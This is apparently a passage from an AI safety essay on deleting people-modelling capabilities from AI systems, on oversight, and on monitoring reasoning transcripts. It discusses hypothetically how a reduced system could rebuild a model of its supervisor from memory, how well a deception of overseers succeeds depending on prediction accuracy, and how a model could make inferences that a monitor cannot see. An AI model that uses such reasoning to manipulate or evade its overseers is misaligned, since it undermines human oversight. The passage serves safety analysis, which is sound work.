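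Predicting people also doesn't always require a model of their minds. A lift controller can learn from past traffic that a crowd arrives at nine, without representing what anyone wants. Nor does the usefulness of a skill show that a system will acquire it. A planner may deliberately look for useful information, but a network in training acquires a skill only if the skill changes its reward or loss often enough. The results from the soup-cooking agents fit this more modest claim, since the agents represented their partners much better when they could assign the jobs.

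Many assistants meet all these conditions. Developers train them on people's approval, which depends on what each person wanted but usually didn't write down. Once the designated parameters are deleted, such training can change only the remaining weights, and it strengthens anything in them that helps predict the user.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text, and the models' knowledge of biological threats did not change. A developer who had removed mind-modelling couldn't count on the same result. Wikipedia often describes people acting on their beliefs, so text that looks harmless may be forget data for this capability.

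A system that keeps notes can also learn about its users without training. The partner agent in Zhou and colleagues' experiment updates its profile of the user after every session without changing its weights. A reduced model with a similar memory could record which of its proposals a supervisor had rejected and look for a pattern. It might then form a usable model of her that inspecting the weights would not reveal.

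### What restrictions could still achieve

A developer can weaken most of these pressures by choosing what the system works on. A system that designs alloys, gets its reward from a simulation, and starts each task with an empty memory sees little evidence about people and gets no reward for using it. This rules out most of today's products but leaves some very valuable research. The difficulty is oversight, because when people inspect the system's reasoning and train it on their verdicts, it learns what they notice. The developer has to give up that kind of training or accept that the system will learn something about the people who judge it.

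A developer could also split the work between two systems, an approach suggested by Zhou and colleagues' design. One system would model the user and write a few lines about what they want, and a second system, with its mind-modelling removed, would do the engineering. This would recover some of the lost usefulness. But the first system would still model people, so the developer would want to keep it weak and unable to do anything except write those lines. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that a provider could let their filtered models consult sensitive material only when working for trusted users.

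Deletion needn't be perfect if it is one safeguard among several, and a crude model of people may be much less dangerous than a trained one. Yudkowsky's proposal permits an approved class of simple human models, perhaps with a somewhat better model of the programmers' intentions, provided that it isn't good enough to manipulate them. Suppose that a deception works only if the system correctly predicts five reactions in a row. If it gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, the deception works 77 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, it works only 17 per cent of the time, and each wrong guess gives the overseers a chance to notice. A crude model offers less protection if the system can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, or if it has time to improve its model between attempts. A system with a crude model can also do harm by accident, for instance by wording a warning in a way that readers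 misunderstand.

Researchers working on gradient routing accept that a very capable model may work out what it lacks from its context, but they argue that having to do so makes it less effective and easier to monitor. A model that still has its mind-modelling parameters can infer within a single forward pass that its overseer hasn't read the log. Once those parameters are deleted, it may have to reason its way there in writing, where a monitor can look for that step. The developer would then have to avoid training the model on its own transcripts, because that could teach it to make the same inference without writing it down.
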